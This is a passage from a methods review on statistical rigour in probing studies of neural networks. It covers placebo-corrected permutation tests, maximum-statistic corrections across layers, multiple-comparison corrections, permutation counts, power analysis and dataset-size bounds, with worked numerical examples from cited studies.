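Braun then applied the protocol to real models in six audits of two sizes of Pythia. On four pairs of sets from the Pile, Pythia's training data, a text-only classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, so the sets were well matched. None of the four audit results was significant. On WikiMIA, which separates Wikipedia texts by date, the text-only classifier scored about 0.855, and the protocol returned no verdict.

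The placebo's accuracy varied across layers by 2.7 to 3.9 points on the Pile and by 12.6 and 29.1 points on WikiMIA. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between this range and the text-only score, and concludes that the correction is largest where it is most needed. The correlation comes from the difference between the Pile and WikiMIA. Among the four Pile audits, the range shrinks as the text-only score rises. Ranges of three or four points may also be mostly noise, because the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5 is about 1.6 points even with 1,000 items.

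A stricter check used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had inserted some of the test questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, either 7 or 50 times. The remaining questions form an ideal reference set because the inserted ones were chosen at random. One of Braun's four audits gave p = 0.0075.

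The permutation test treated the placebo as an exact number, although it came from one random split of the reference items. Braun repeated the split with eight seeds in each audit. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the placebo correction's contribution to T was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null distribution used to judge the result.

To include this noise, the revised protocol adds a random error to each permuted statistic:

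T̃_b = T_b + ε_b, with ε_b drawn from N(0, σ_b²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the placebo's contribution across splits. If σ₀ is the standard deviation of the original null distribution, the widened one has a standard deviation of √(σ₀² + σ_b²). The p-value is then the rank of the observed T among the widened values.

| Times inserted | Text that the probe read | σ_b/σ₀ | p with a fixed baseline | p with the widened null |
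|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 1.30 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 1.56 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 1.31 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 1.30 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The change in the third row can be checked with a normal approximation. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. With σ_b/σ₀ = 1.31, the null distribution becomes √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. The same result is 1.48 of the wider distribution's standard deviations above the mean, which gives p = 0.070, close to the reported 0.0745.

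There were other reasons to doubt the detection. More repetitions should give a stronger signal, but the significant result came from the model that had seen the questions only 7 times. Reading only the question gave a T of the opposite sign for the same questions, and the result was not significant without the placebo correction.

If the errors are normal and independent, a nominal 5 per cent test that ignores baseline noise would give false positives in 16 to 19 per cent of studies for the ratios in the table. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports simulated probe tests with a smaller error. The true standard deviation was about 20 per cent larger than the test assumed, and 7 to 11 per cent of runs gave false positives. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by 1.4 reduced this to 2 to 4 per cent.

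The problem did not appear in the simulations because their key came directly from the variable that made the texts differ. On real text, a key such as length is only a rough proxy for whatever distinguishes the two sets, so the baseline varies a lot from split to split. When Braun degraded the key in simulation, the placebo's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

### Doubts about the widened null

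The formula assumes that the placebo's error is normal and independent of the error in the real comparison. Braun calls both assumptions unproven and worries that the widening may be too small because the two calculations share reference items. The widened null is too narrow if the two errors are negatively correlated and too wide if they are positively correlated.

Eight splits also give only a rough estimate of σ_b. Even if they were independent and normal, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of 1.31 would run from about 0.87 to 2.67, and the corresponding p-values from 0.03 to 0.20. Repeated splits of one dataset also leave out the variation that new items would add. Braun recommends treating a result near the threshold as unresolved and suggests nested resampling as a better method. Averaging the placebo over many splits would reduce the noise from choosing one split, but not the noise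 from the items.

Widening the null distribution does not reduce bias. In one audit, the best split the search found separated the reference items less strongly than the real sets differed (0.497 against 0.515 at the embeddings). Braun says the sign of the resulting bias is unknown.

### What one single-author study can support

The simulations show that these shortcuts can fail badly, since one clear counterexample is enough and 79 false positives in 80 runs is clear even if the exact count is slightly off. They don't show how often published studies fail in the same way, because Braun chose the number of items, the size of the surface difference and the relation between layers, and wrote both simulators as well as the protocol they tested. The real audits then revealed a source of variance that the simulations had not. The text also has small errors, such as giving the range of corrected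 false positive rates as "0.083 to 0.083" where the table has 0.033 to 0.083. The code is public and runs on a laptop, so other researchers could easily check all of this.

The audits of contaminated models cover one benchmark and one model size. They show that a p-value of 0.0075 depended on a single random split, but not whether a better probe could detect the contamination. The variance of a difference between two estimates depends on the variance of each, so the baseline's variance needs to be counted regardless of Braun's data.

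Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed text baselines for four published probing studies, gave each a 95 per cent interval, and warned that an underestimated baseline inflates the probe's apparent advantage. One study had probed two sizes of Llama-2 for the coordinates of places in New York City, with R-squared values of 0.22 and 0.36. A baseline using only short letter sequences from the place names reached 0.33, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.37, so neither probe clearly beat it. For places worldwide, the probes scored well above the baseline of 0.61. These intervals cover only the baseline's error, so testing whether a probe score just outside one beats the baseline would still require an interval for the difference between the two scores.

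## What changes when many layers, probes or tasks are searched?

The tests so far assume that the researcher chose the layer in advance. But researchers often train a probe at every layer, sometimes with several designs or penalties, and report the best result. The best of many scores tends to be high even when all are noise, so the comparison is unfair unless researchers run the same search for the control.

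### The highest of 24 noise scores

Suppose that a network has 24 layers, that none of them carries the property, and that the probes' scores at different layers are independent. Testing each layer at the 0.05 threshold then gives at least one false positive with probability

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71.

If the scores are also normally distributed, the highest of the 24 is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. With the invented example's control mean of 0.520 and standard deviation of 0.025, that is 0.569, above the real score of 0.560. If a researcher found 0.560 at the best of 24 layers and compared it with 99 controls at that layer only, they would still get p = 0.06. But the best of 24 noise layers would score at least 0.560 in about 74 per cent of studies.

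These figures are for independent layers. In a transformer, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are correlated. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the highest of 24 scores would average only 0.62 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14 per cent. A fixed correction for 24 tests, which is about right for independent layers, would therefore be far too strict for highly correlated ones.

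### The maximum-statistic test

A permutation test can account for the search without estimating the correlation. It compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

1. List every layer, probe design and setting that the search covers.
2. Train and score a probe for each entry on the list, using the true labels. Record the highest score, M₀.
3. Shuffle the labels once, and use this labelling for every entry.
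4. Retrain and score all the probes, and keep only the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles to get M₁, …, M_B. Rank M₀ among them and compute p with the usual formula.

The result is a p-value for the whole search. The researcher can also compare every other layer's score with the same B maxima to get a corrected p-value for each layer. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that this works because such an error occurs exactly when the highest score passes the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) adds that a threshold based on any other score would ignore the chance that a higher score occurs elsewhere.

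Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If a shuffled labelling happens to correlate with text length, probes score higher at every layer that encodes text length, just as they would if the true labels correlated with length by chance. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the maxima would behave as if the layers were independent, so they would usually be too high and the test would miss real effects.

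The same principle applies to other searches. With random-weight controls, the researcher reads all the layers from the same random network. If the search covers several tasks that label the same items, each shuffle moves all of an item's labels together.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The classifier was a single direction, computed from the differences between the model's activations for true and false versions of 45 sentences. Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the scan of 29 layers for each of 200 permutations. The highest AUROC across layers averaged 0.588, compared with 0.500 for guessing, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. A best-layer score of 0.600 would therefore have been unremarkable. With the real labels, the maximum was 0.938, well above the highest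 score from any permutation.

A larger search raises the noise level further. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads in the language model Mistral-7B for ones where the distances between demographic groups match the differences in their survey answers. The search covered six ways of grouping people, such as by race and religion. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the highest correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the grouping. A correlation of 0.40 might be interesting at a head chosen in advance, but it could easily be noise if it is the highest of 1,024. With the real groups, the best heads reached 0.45 to 0.74, each above the 95th percentile for its grouping.

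### Layers with different spreads

The maximum of raw scores across layers depends most on the layers whose control scores vary most. Suppose 24 independent layers all have control scores averaging 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.015 in 23 layers and 0.045 in the other. The noisy layer then largely determines the maximum, whose 95th percentile is about 0.574. A score of 0.560 at one of the other layers would fall below that threshold, even though it is four standard deviations above the layer's control mean.

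Standardising each layer's scores fixes this. If S_bℓ is the score of draw b at layer ℓ, the researcher computes

z_bℓ = (S_bℓ − m_ℓ) / s_ℓ

and takes the highest z in each draw. Here m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of all B + 1 scores at that layer. They include the real score, so the formula treats it in the same way as the controls. In the example, the 95th percentile of the highest z is about 2.86, and a layer four standard deviations above its mean easily passes. Subtracting m_ℓ also matters when the controls have different averages at different layers, because the highest raw score and the largest gap may then belong to different layers.

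### Compare the best layer with the best layer

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. They trained the probes on textbook-style prose and also tested them on versions that a language model had rewritten in three other styles. They trained a probe at every second layer and, for each combination of model and style, reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test items.

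As a check, they shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes. The shuffled probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, and the main text cites this figure as evidence that the real probes detect correctness. But the real scores come from the best layer, and at the best layer the shuffled scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.622, with an average of 0.557. These are the fair comparisons, averaged over the four models:

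| Style | True labels, best layer | Shuffled labels, best layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 | 0.236 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.175 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.138 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.053 |

For clinical notes, using the all-layer average of 0.488 as the baseline would have raised the gap from 0.053 to 0.143. The highest shuffled score, 0.622, exceeds two of the 16 real scores, although those two belong to a different style.

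Choosing the best layer could by itself explain most of the rise in the shuffled scores. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect test answers, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.041 if the items are independent. The highest AUROC among 15 independent layers would then average about 0.57.

The appendix compares the shuffled scores with true-label scores of 0.71 to 0.77. That range matches the four models' averages over all styles in a version of the evaluation where most test questions for three of the styles were also in the training data. On held-out questions alone, the averages run from 0.69 to 0.73. The table above uses held-out questions for the true labels. Its gaps are approximate because the description of the check doesn't specify which questions were used for the shuffled scores.

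The description also omits the number of shuffles. The appendix lists one score for each combination, without a spread, which is what a single shuffle would produce. The textbook gap is large enough that more shuffles probably wouldn't change the conclusion. The gap for clinical notes is only slightly more than one standard deviation of a guessing probe's score. Deciding whether it is noise would take many shuffles, each with its own search for the best layer.

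### Repeat every choice in every control draw

Real and control scores have to come from the same procedure, including every choice made with the labels. If the researcher used the real labels to choose the real probe's layer, penalty or seed, they have to repeat that selection for each control draw, using that draw's own labels. Skipping this step inflates the gap, as does picking a favourable control draw.

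In its main tests, *Same Evidence, Different Target* fixed the layer and the penalty before scoring the 49 pairs of prompts in its benchmark, so all 1,000 permutations could use the same values. It also tested whether the probes work on unfamiliar kinds of causal question. For each of nine kinds, the study removed the related examples from a separate training set, chose one of five penalties by six-fold cross-validation on the rest, and trained a new probe. Every permutation had to repeat this search and training, which took 9 × (5 × 6 + 1) = 279 fits per permutation, or 279,000 in total.

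The tuned probes classified both prompts correctly in 20 of the 49 pairs, and the probes with the fixed penalty did so in 21, with p = 0.001 for both. The search never used the benchmark prompts, so it could not inflate the real score directly. The permutations still had to repeat the search because they shuffled the training labels it had used.

Tuning the penalty on the training data raised the number of correct pairs from 21 to 29 for Qwen3-8B, one of the three models. Ranking that 29 among results from permutations that all used the original penalty would not be a valid test.

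As with the ridge shortcut, steps that never use the labels don't need to be repeated for each shuffle. In one analysis of brain recordings, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reduced the activations to 200 dimensions, rescaled them and refitted the probe for each of 100 shuffles. The first two steps depend only on the activations, and the folds stayed the same, so those steps should give the same result every time. Repeating them does guard against an overlooked use of the labels.

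### Choose the layer on separate data

A researcher who settled on layer 14 after trying several prompts and looking at a few charts cannot repeat that process for 999 shuffles. They can instead divide the items in two, make all the choices on one part, and train, test and shuffle on the other. The second part's labels did not influence the choice of layer, so the controls can be run on that layer alone.

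Choosing heads on one part of the data and measuring them on another gives a fairer estimate of the effect. The maximum-statistic test shows whether the best score is higher than a search through noise would produce, but it doesn't correct the score, which remains too high. Robbani therefore chose heads on half of the demographic groups and measured them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. A second check chose heads using three wordings of the prompt and measured them on a fourth. For groups defined by race and religion, the best correlation over all heads was 0.45, with a corrected p-value of 0.0155, but the two checks gave estimates of 0.21 to 0.32. For age and political party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

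Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step, which makes the choice of layer less reliable and the final score noisier. Holding out a wording instead avoids this problem, but it offers less protection because the groups and their survey answers stay the same. If the best head matches those particular groups by chance, it may do so in every wording.

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a layer. *Excess Separability* takes a weighted sum over layers, with the weights set in advance, so there is only one test.

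### Finding the first layer that carries a property

Some studies search for the earliest layer at which a probe succeeds, and correlation between layers makes this search more error-prone. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, examined a common rule that selects the first of three consecutive layers whose scores pass their thresholds. They simulated 65 stages of activations with a weak signal that began at stage 20. When neighbouring stages were independent, the rule selected stage 22. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, it selected stage 1, because when one score passes by chance, its neighbours tend to pass too. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the correct answer.

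They then applied both rules to Boltz-1, a 48-block model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. The probe had to identify the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. Each of 100 permutations shuffled the labels within every protein and used the same shuffle at every block, which gave a curve of control scores across all the blocks. The researchers tested each control curve against thresholds computed from the other 99. The three-block rule detected a signal in 12 to 17 per cent of these curves and the five-block rule in 4 to 7 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent. With 100 curves, the standard error near 5 per cent is about two percentage points, so the three-block rule clearly misses the target and the five-block rule is consistent with it.

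Separate shuffles at each block would have made the three-block rule appear safe, because they make chance runs of high scores look rarer than they are. This makes a test based on a run of layers too lenient, although separate shuffles make a test based on the maximum score too strict.

### Corrections across separate claims

A study may also make several distinct claims, for example that a network encodes tense, number and sentiment. Each property can be tested with its own maximum statistic over the layers, giving one p-value per property. If the tests used different data or different kinds of control, there may be no single shuffle that applies to all of them, but two standard corrections for multiple tests need only the p-values.

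The Holm correction sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest. It compares the lowest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The claims before that point count as significant. The probability of even one false positive is then at most α, however the tests depend on one another.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For m tests and a maximum acceptable rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m, then declares the k results with the lowest p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

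Suppose that the researcher with the invented probe tests five properties, each with 99 controls, and uses 0.05 for both α and q:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Two claims pass the Holm correction and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a short list of claims where one false positive would be serious, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad screening study whose results others will check.

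The smallest attainable p-value, 1/(B + 1), limits both corrections. With B = 99 controls it is 0.01, which equals Holm's first threshold for five claims. A sixth claim would lower that threshold to 0.0083, and no result could pass, however large its gap. *permApprox (2026)* notes more generally that permutation p-values lie on a grid, which can be too coarse when a test needs very small values.

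Jiang used Holm's correction for eight tests of whether removing a direction from a network's activations harms performance more than removing random directions. With 500 random directions per test, the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or 0.016 after multiplying by eight. All the corrected values were close to this minimum, at 0.02 or lower. *Same Evidence, Different Target* reports p = 0.001 for each of its three main tests of complete pairs, which Holm's correction raised to 0.003. The study corrected its tests in separate groups, a choice that can change whether a borderline result is significant. It made no difference here, because correcting all ten tests together would have raised these values only to about 0.01.

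Benjamini–Hochberg is less sensitive to the limit that the number of permutations sets on p-values when many results are strong. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, compared the similarities that different models assign to pairs of words. In every comparison the real score exceeded all 1,000 permutations, so every p-value was 1/1,001. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the largest p-value with q itself and, if it passes, rejects every null hypothesis, so all the comparisons remained significant. At the 0.05 level, Holm would have rejected nothing if there had been more than 50 comparisons, because its first threshold would have been below 1/1,001.

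An isolated effect needs a smaller p-value to count as significant than one found alongside many others. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts (2026)* tested whether two layers of a language model differ in how well they predict activity in each of 416 brain regions. If only one region differs, its p-value must be at most 0.05/416, or 0.00012. The study used 10,000 permutations, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0001, just below that threshold. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest would have been about 0.001, and at least nine regions would have had to reach it for any to count as significant.

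## How many control draws, test items and seeds are enough?

Correcting for hundreds of tests can require 10,000 permutations, but no number of permutations makes up for too few test items. More control draws give a more precise p-value for the data already collected, but they don't narrow the spread of the control scores, which depends on the test items, the number of independent groups among them and how the probes were trained.

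### What more control draws improve

Suppose a researcher could run every possible shuffle. The share that scores at least as high as the real result would be the exact p-value, p. With only B random shuffles, the researcher estimates that share with a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p)/B).

For the invented probe, suppose that p is exactly 0.055. A researcher who repeats the test on the same data with new shuffles will sometimes get a result on the other side of the 0.05 threshold:

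| Control draws | Standard error when p = 0.05 | Chance of a result at or below 0.05 when p = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.022 | 36% |
| 999 | 0.007 | 23% |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | 1% |

*Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* defines resampling risk as the probability that the estimated p-value falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Researchers set different targets for precision. *Permutation inference methods for multivariate meta-analysis* (2018) used 2,400 permutations to keep the standard error at 0.0044 when p is 0.05. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends enough draws that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same answer, and calculates that estimating a p-value of 0.025 to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 15,000.

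A test with few draws is still valid, because the p-value formula (1 + b)/(B + 1) limits false positives for any B. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) points out that this guarantee is an average over datasets. On a particular dataset, a lucky set of shuffles can give a significant result that the full set would not.

Drawing thousands of controls is unnecessary when the result is clear after 50. But adding controls until the p-value reaches 0.05 produces too many false positives. Testing after 19 controls, and again after 39 if the first result was not significant, raises the false positive rate from 5 to 6.2 per cent. Sequential methods account for this repeated testing. The algorithm in *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* stops early in clear cases and continues in close ones. It keeps the resampling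 risk, which is the chance of reaching a different decision than unlimited draws would give, below a chosen limit. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) introduces strategies that remove this risk for some p-values below the threshold.

### Testing with 20 draws

*Learning to Read Out* used 20 control draws per comparison, so a category of word meaning had to beat all 20 to reach p ≤ 0.05. A category with an exact p-value of 0.03 would do so only 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰). The study used few draws because it tested 35 categories at 32 stages of training against two kinds of randomised control, and even 20 draws each required 44,800 control probes.

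The study's conclusion is based on the categories as a group, which provide much stronger evidence than any single test. By training step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both kinds of control. If no category were decodable, at most about three would do so on average.

Nineteen draws would have been slightly better than 20. With either number, a result is significant only if no control reaches it, and a twentieth draw adds another chance that one will. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) studies this effect, which can be large. If the exact p-value is 0.02, the result is significant in 68 per cent of tests with 19 draws, 46 per cent with 38 and 82 per cent with 39. The percentage rises at 39 because a result can then be significant even if one control reaches it. For a threshold of 0.05, researchers should therefore choose the number of draws,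 B, so that B + 1 is a multiple of 20 (for example, B = 19, 39, 99 or 999).

### When participants are the limit

More shuffles would have done little to strengthen the comparison of Alzheimer's disease with frontotemporal dementia in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*. The p-value from 100 shuffles is 0.099, with a standard error of 0.030. Another 10,000 shuffles would estimate the p-value more precisely, but the shuffled scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.106, which is large next to the gap of 0.153.

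The recordings contain 11,267 epochs but come from only 59 people, and each person has one diagnosis. The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy participants included 65 people and had an equally wide spread. It reached significance only because its real score was much higher, at 0.860.

If the true gap is 0.153 and the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, a study would need about 175 people to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Cutting the same recordings into more epochs would not help.

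Another task in the same paper has a much narrower null distribution. The probe was used to distinguish seizures from other brain activity in 23 patients. Each patient contributed epochs of both kinds, so the researchers could shuffle labels within patients. The control scores averaged 0.502, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. This standard deviation is probably too small, because a seizure usually spans several neighbouring four-second epochs and the shuffle breaks up these runs. The underestimate hardly matters here because the real score, 0.793, is so far above the control scores.

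### Estimating power by simulation

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, and researchers often treat 80 per cent as the minimum. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating it by simulation before collecting data:

1. Choose the effect size to detect, the number of items and any other quantities the test depends on, such as the variance.
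2. Generate an artificial dataset with those properties.
3. Run the planned test on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

For a probe with controls, each artificial dataset consists of one real score and B control scores. If the items come in groups, such as tokens from the same text, the simulation has to generate whole groups.

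Suppose the hypothetical probe's true advantage over its controls is 0.040, and that real and control scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025. The test's power is then 42 per cent with 19 controls and 48 per cent with an unlimited number, so it would miss the effect about half the time however many controls were drawn.

Adding test items can raise the power to at most about 66 per cent, because even an unlimited number would remove only the sampling error and leave the standard deviation of about 0.019 that comes from new labellings and retraining. To reach 80 per cent, the researcher would also have to make the scores less sensitive to training, for example by using more training items or averaging several runs for every real and control score.

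### Power for paired predictions

When the control keeps the true labels, as a network with random weights does, the researcher can compare two trained probes item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If c is the number that only the real probe gets right and b the number that only the control gets right, the statistic is

χ² = (c − b)²/(c + b).

If the two probes are equally accurate, each of these items is equally likely to favour either probe, and χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. In the earlier MathVista comparison, with c = 83 and b = 40, χ² is 15.0.

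The power of this test depends on the number of items, the difference in accuracy and how often the probes agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. For accuracies of 0.560 and 0.520, the normal approximation gives:

| Agreement | Power with 1,000 items | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 2,450 |
| 80% | 81% | 980 |
| 90% | 98% | 490 |

Two probes with these accuracies would agree on about half the items if their errors were unrelated. A small pilot is enough to roughly estimate the agreement. Card and colleagues found that, among systems submitted to the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, agreement on validation data correlated at 0.99 with agreement on test data. The test still treats both probes as fixed, so its power does not measure how likely a retrained probe is to show the same difference.

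Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 1,000 items and 50 per cent agreement, an observed gap must be at least 0.044 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap of 0.040. The average significant gap would be about 0.060. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration in language-processing research. For SST-2, a sentiment benchmark with 1,821 test sentences, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best one by 1.02 percentage points for 80 per cent power. Published claims of improvement averaged 0.57 points.

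They also advise against computing a study's power from its own observed effect. A result at the threshold always gives an observed power of about 50 per cent, whatever the true effect is, so the calculation only restates the p-value. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, can resample the observed differences to plot power against sample size. Such a plot can help plan the next study, but any error in the observed effect carries over into the plot.

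### A formula for the size of a probing dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022) proposed using a pilot study to choose the size of a dataset. The researcher trains two probing setups, such as the same probe on two networks, on a small dataset and measures the difference Δ between their error rates. A bound from learning theory then gives the number of training items needed to tell the setups apart.

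The bound limits how much worse a trained probe can be than the best probe of its type. If a probe type contains |F| possible classifiers and the researcher has n training items, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is no more than

B(n, δ) = √(2(ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/n).

Two probes can each fall short by this much, so the method requires Δ to exceed 2B, which gives

n = 8(ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/Δ².

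Most of the recommended sizes in the paper match this formula with δ = 10⁻⁸.

The preprint, however, miscounts the classifiers. A linear probe for two classes has D + 1 parameters, where D is the length of the activation vector, and a computer typically stores each parameter in 32 bits. The preprint counts 2³² × (D + 1) classifiers. But every value of one parameter can occur with every value of the others, so the choices multiply. Two parameters with ten possible values each allow 100 combinations, not 20. The correct count is

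|F| = 2^(32(D + 1)).

With D = 4,096 and 65,536 training items, the preprint's count gives the published bound, B = 0.039, but the correct count gives B = 1.67. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.67 rules nothing out. For one comparison with D = 768, the correct count raises the recommended number of training items from 22,263 to about 7.9 million.

Zhu and colleagues also extend the bound to the gap between a real task and a control task. Either probe can fall short, so they add the two bounds. If both equal B, the total is 2B, and getting back to B takes four times as many training items. The addition is sound, but the miscount in the original bound carries over. The combined bound also assumes the worst case for both probes, even though some of their errors may cancel. It treats the control labels as fixed, so it doesn't cover the variation between random labellings.

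### What the power experiments support

The experiments in the same paper don't depend on the bound. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on subsets of different sizes, with five seeds for each subset, and estimated the power to detect a difference. They used four times as many training items as test items. One task was detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, and another was identifying the tense. In one comparison, they damaged BERT by training it further on scrambled text. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that don't depend on context.

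| Comparison | Test items for sufficient power | Matching training items | Training items recommended by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 256 | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe, tense | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Linear and MLP probes, swapped words | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

The formula recommended at least nine times as many training items as the first two comparisons needed. Every size it recommended for BERT and GloVe exceeded the 120,000 examples that exist for the task. The paper found that its recommended sizes have sufficient power, but this only weakly supports the formula, because almost any very large size would have had sufficient power. Zhu and colleagues call the recommendations for the linear and MLP probes meaningless.

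The recommendations also depend heavily on the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, four pilots found differences of 0.032 to 0.049, but one with 4,096 test items found only 0.0091. Because the formula divides by Δ², this smaller difference raised the recommendation to 4.6 million. The paper attributes such jumps to probes that trained poorly.

The required number of test items varies greatly between comparisons, so a dataset large enough for one claim can be far too small for another. In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to GloVe vectors and tested whether probes could distinguish the noisy vectors from the originals. They needed 1,024 test items when the noise had a variance of 0.1, and up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03.

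None of these experiments measured the power to detect a gap between a real task and a control task. The paper leaves comparisons between different tasks for future work because its version of McNemar's test compares two setups on the same task. A researcher who wants to know that power has to estimate it by simulation.

### A worked budget

A pilot shows which source of error is largest, and therefore which repetitions are most useful to add. In the seizure study, the pretrained network's scores had a standard deviation of 0.183 across 23 patients, so the standard error of their average was about 0.038. Three control networks with random weights averaged 0.687, 0.691 and 0.696. More patients could have changed the estimated gap of 0.102 substantially, but more random networks would barely have changed it.

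For the invented probe, suppose that the pilot uses 1,000 test items, one set of 4,000 training items, one seed and ten controls. Its estimates, as standard deviations, are 0.0157 for the test items, 0.015 for the choice of training items, 0.010 for the seed and 0.025 for a single control. If these errors are independent, the variance of the gap is

0.0157² + 0.015² + 0.010² + 0.025²/10 = 0.00063,

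and the standard error is 0.0252. The researcher can now compare possible improvements:

| Change to the pilot | Standard error of the gap | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 99 controls instead of 10 | 0.0240 | 89 probes |
| Ten seeds instead of one | 0.0233 | 9 probes |
| 4,000 test items instead of 1,000 | 0.0212 | 3,000 labelled items |
| Four separate training sets, each with its own seed | 0.0198 | 3 probes and 12,000 labelled items |

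The 89 additional controls reduce the standard error by less than 5 per cent. They may still be necessary for the permutation test, since with ten controls the p-value can't fall below 0.09. The four training sets help most because they reduce two components, but they also require the most labelling. Repeatedly splitting the same 5,000 items would require less labelling but help less, because the training sets would overlap.

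If labels are scarce, the researcher might add test items first, since this brings most of the benefit for a quarter of the labelling. Training items are then the largest source of error. Using 4,000 test items, four training sets and 99 controls lowers the standard error to 0.0122, so a gap of 0.040 would have an interval from 0.016 to 0.064. For the permutation test, each control score would have to be averaged over the same four training sets as the real score, so the 99 controls would require 396 probes.

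The pilot's estimates are uncertain. With ten controls and normal errors, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With three seeds, the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times, so a component that looks negligible after three seeds may not be.

The pilot's gap is an even less reliable basis for planning. With a standard error of 0.0252, an observed gap of 0.040 is compatible with a true gap of 0.020, which would take four times as much data to detect. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter to the claim, and to test the claim on items not used in the pilot.
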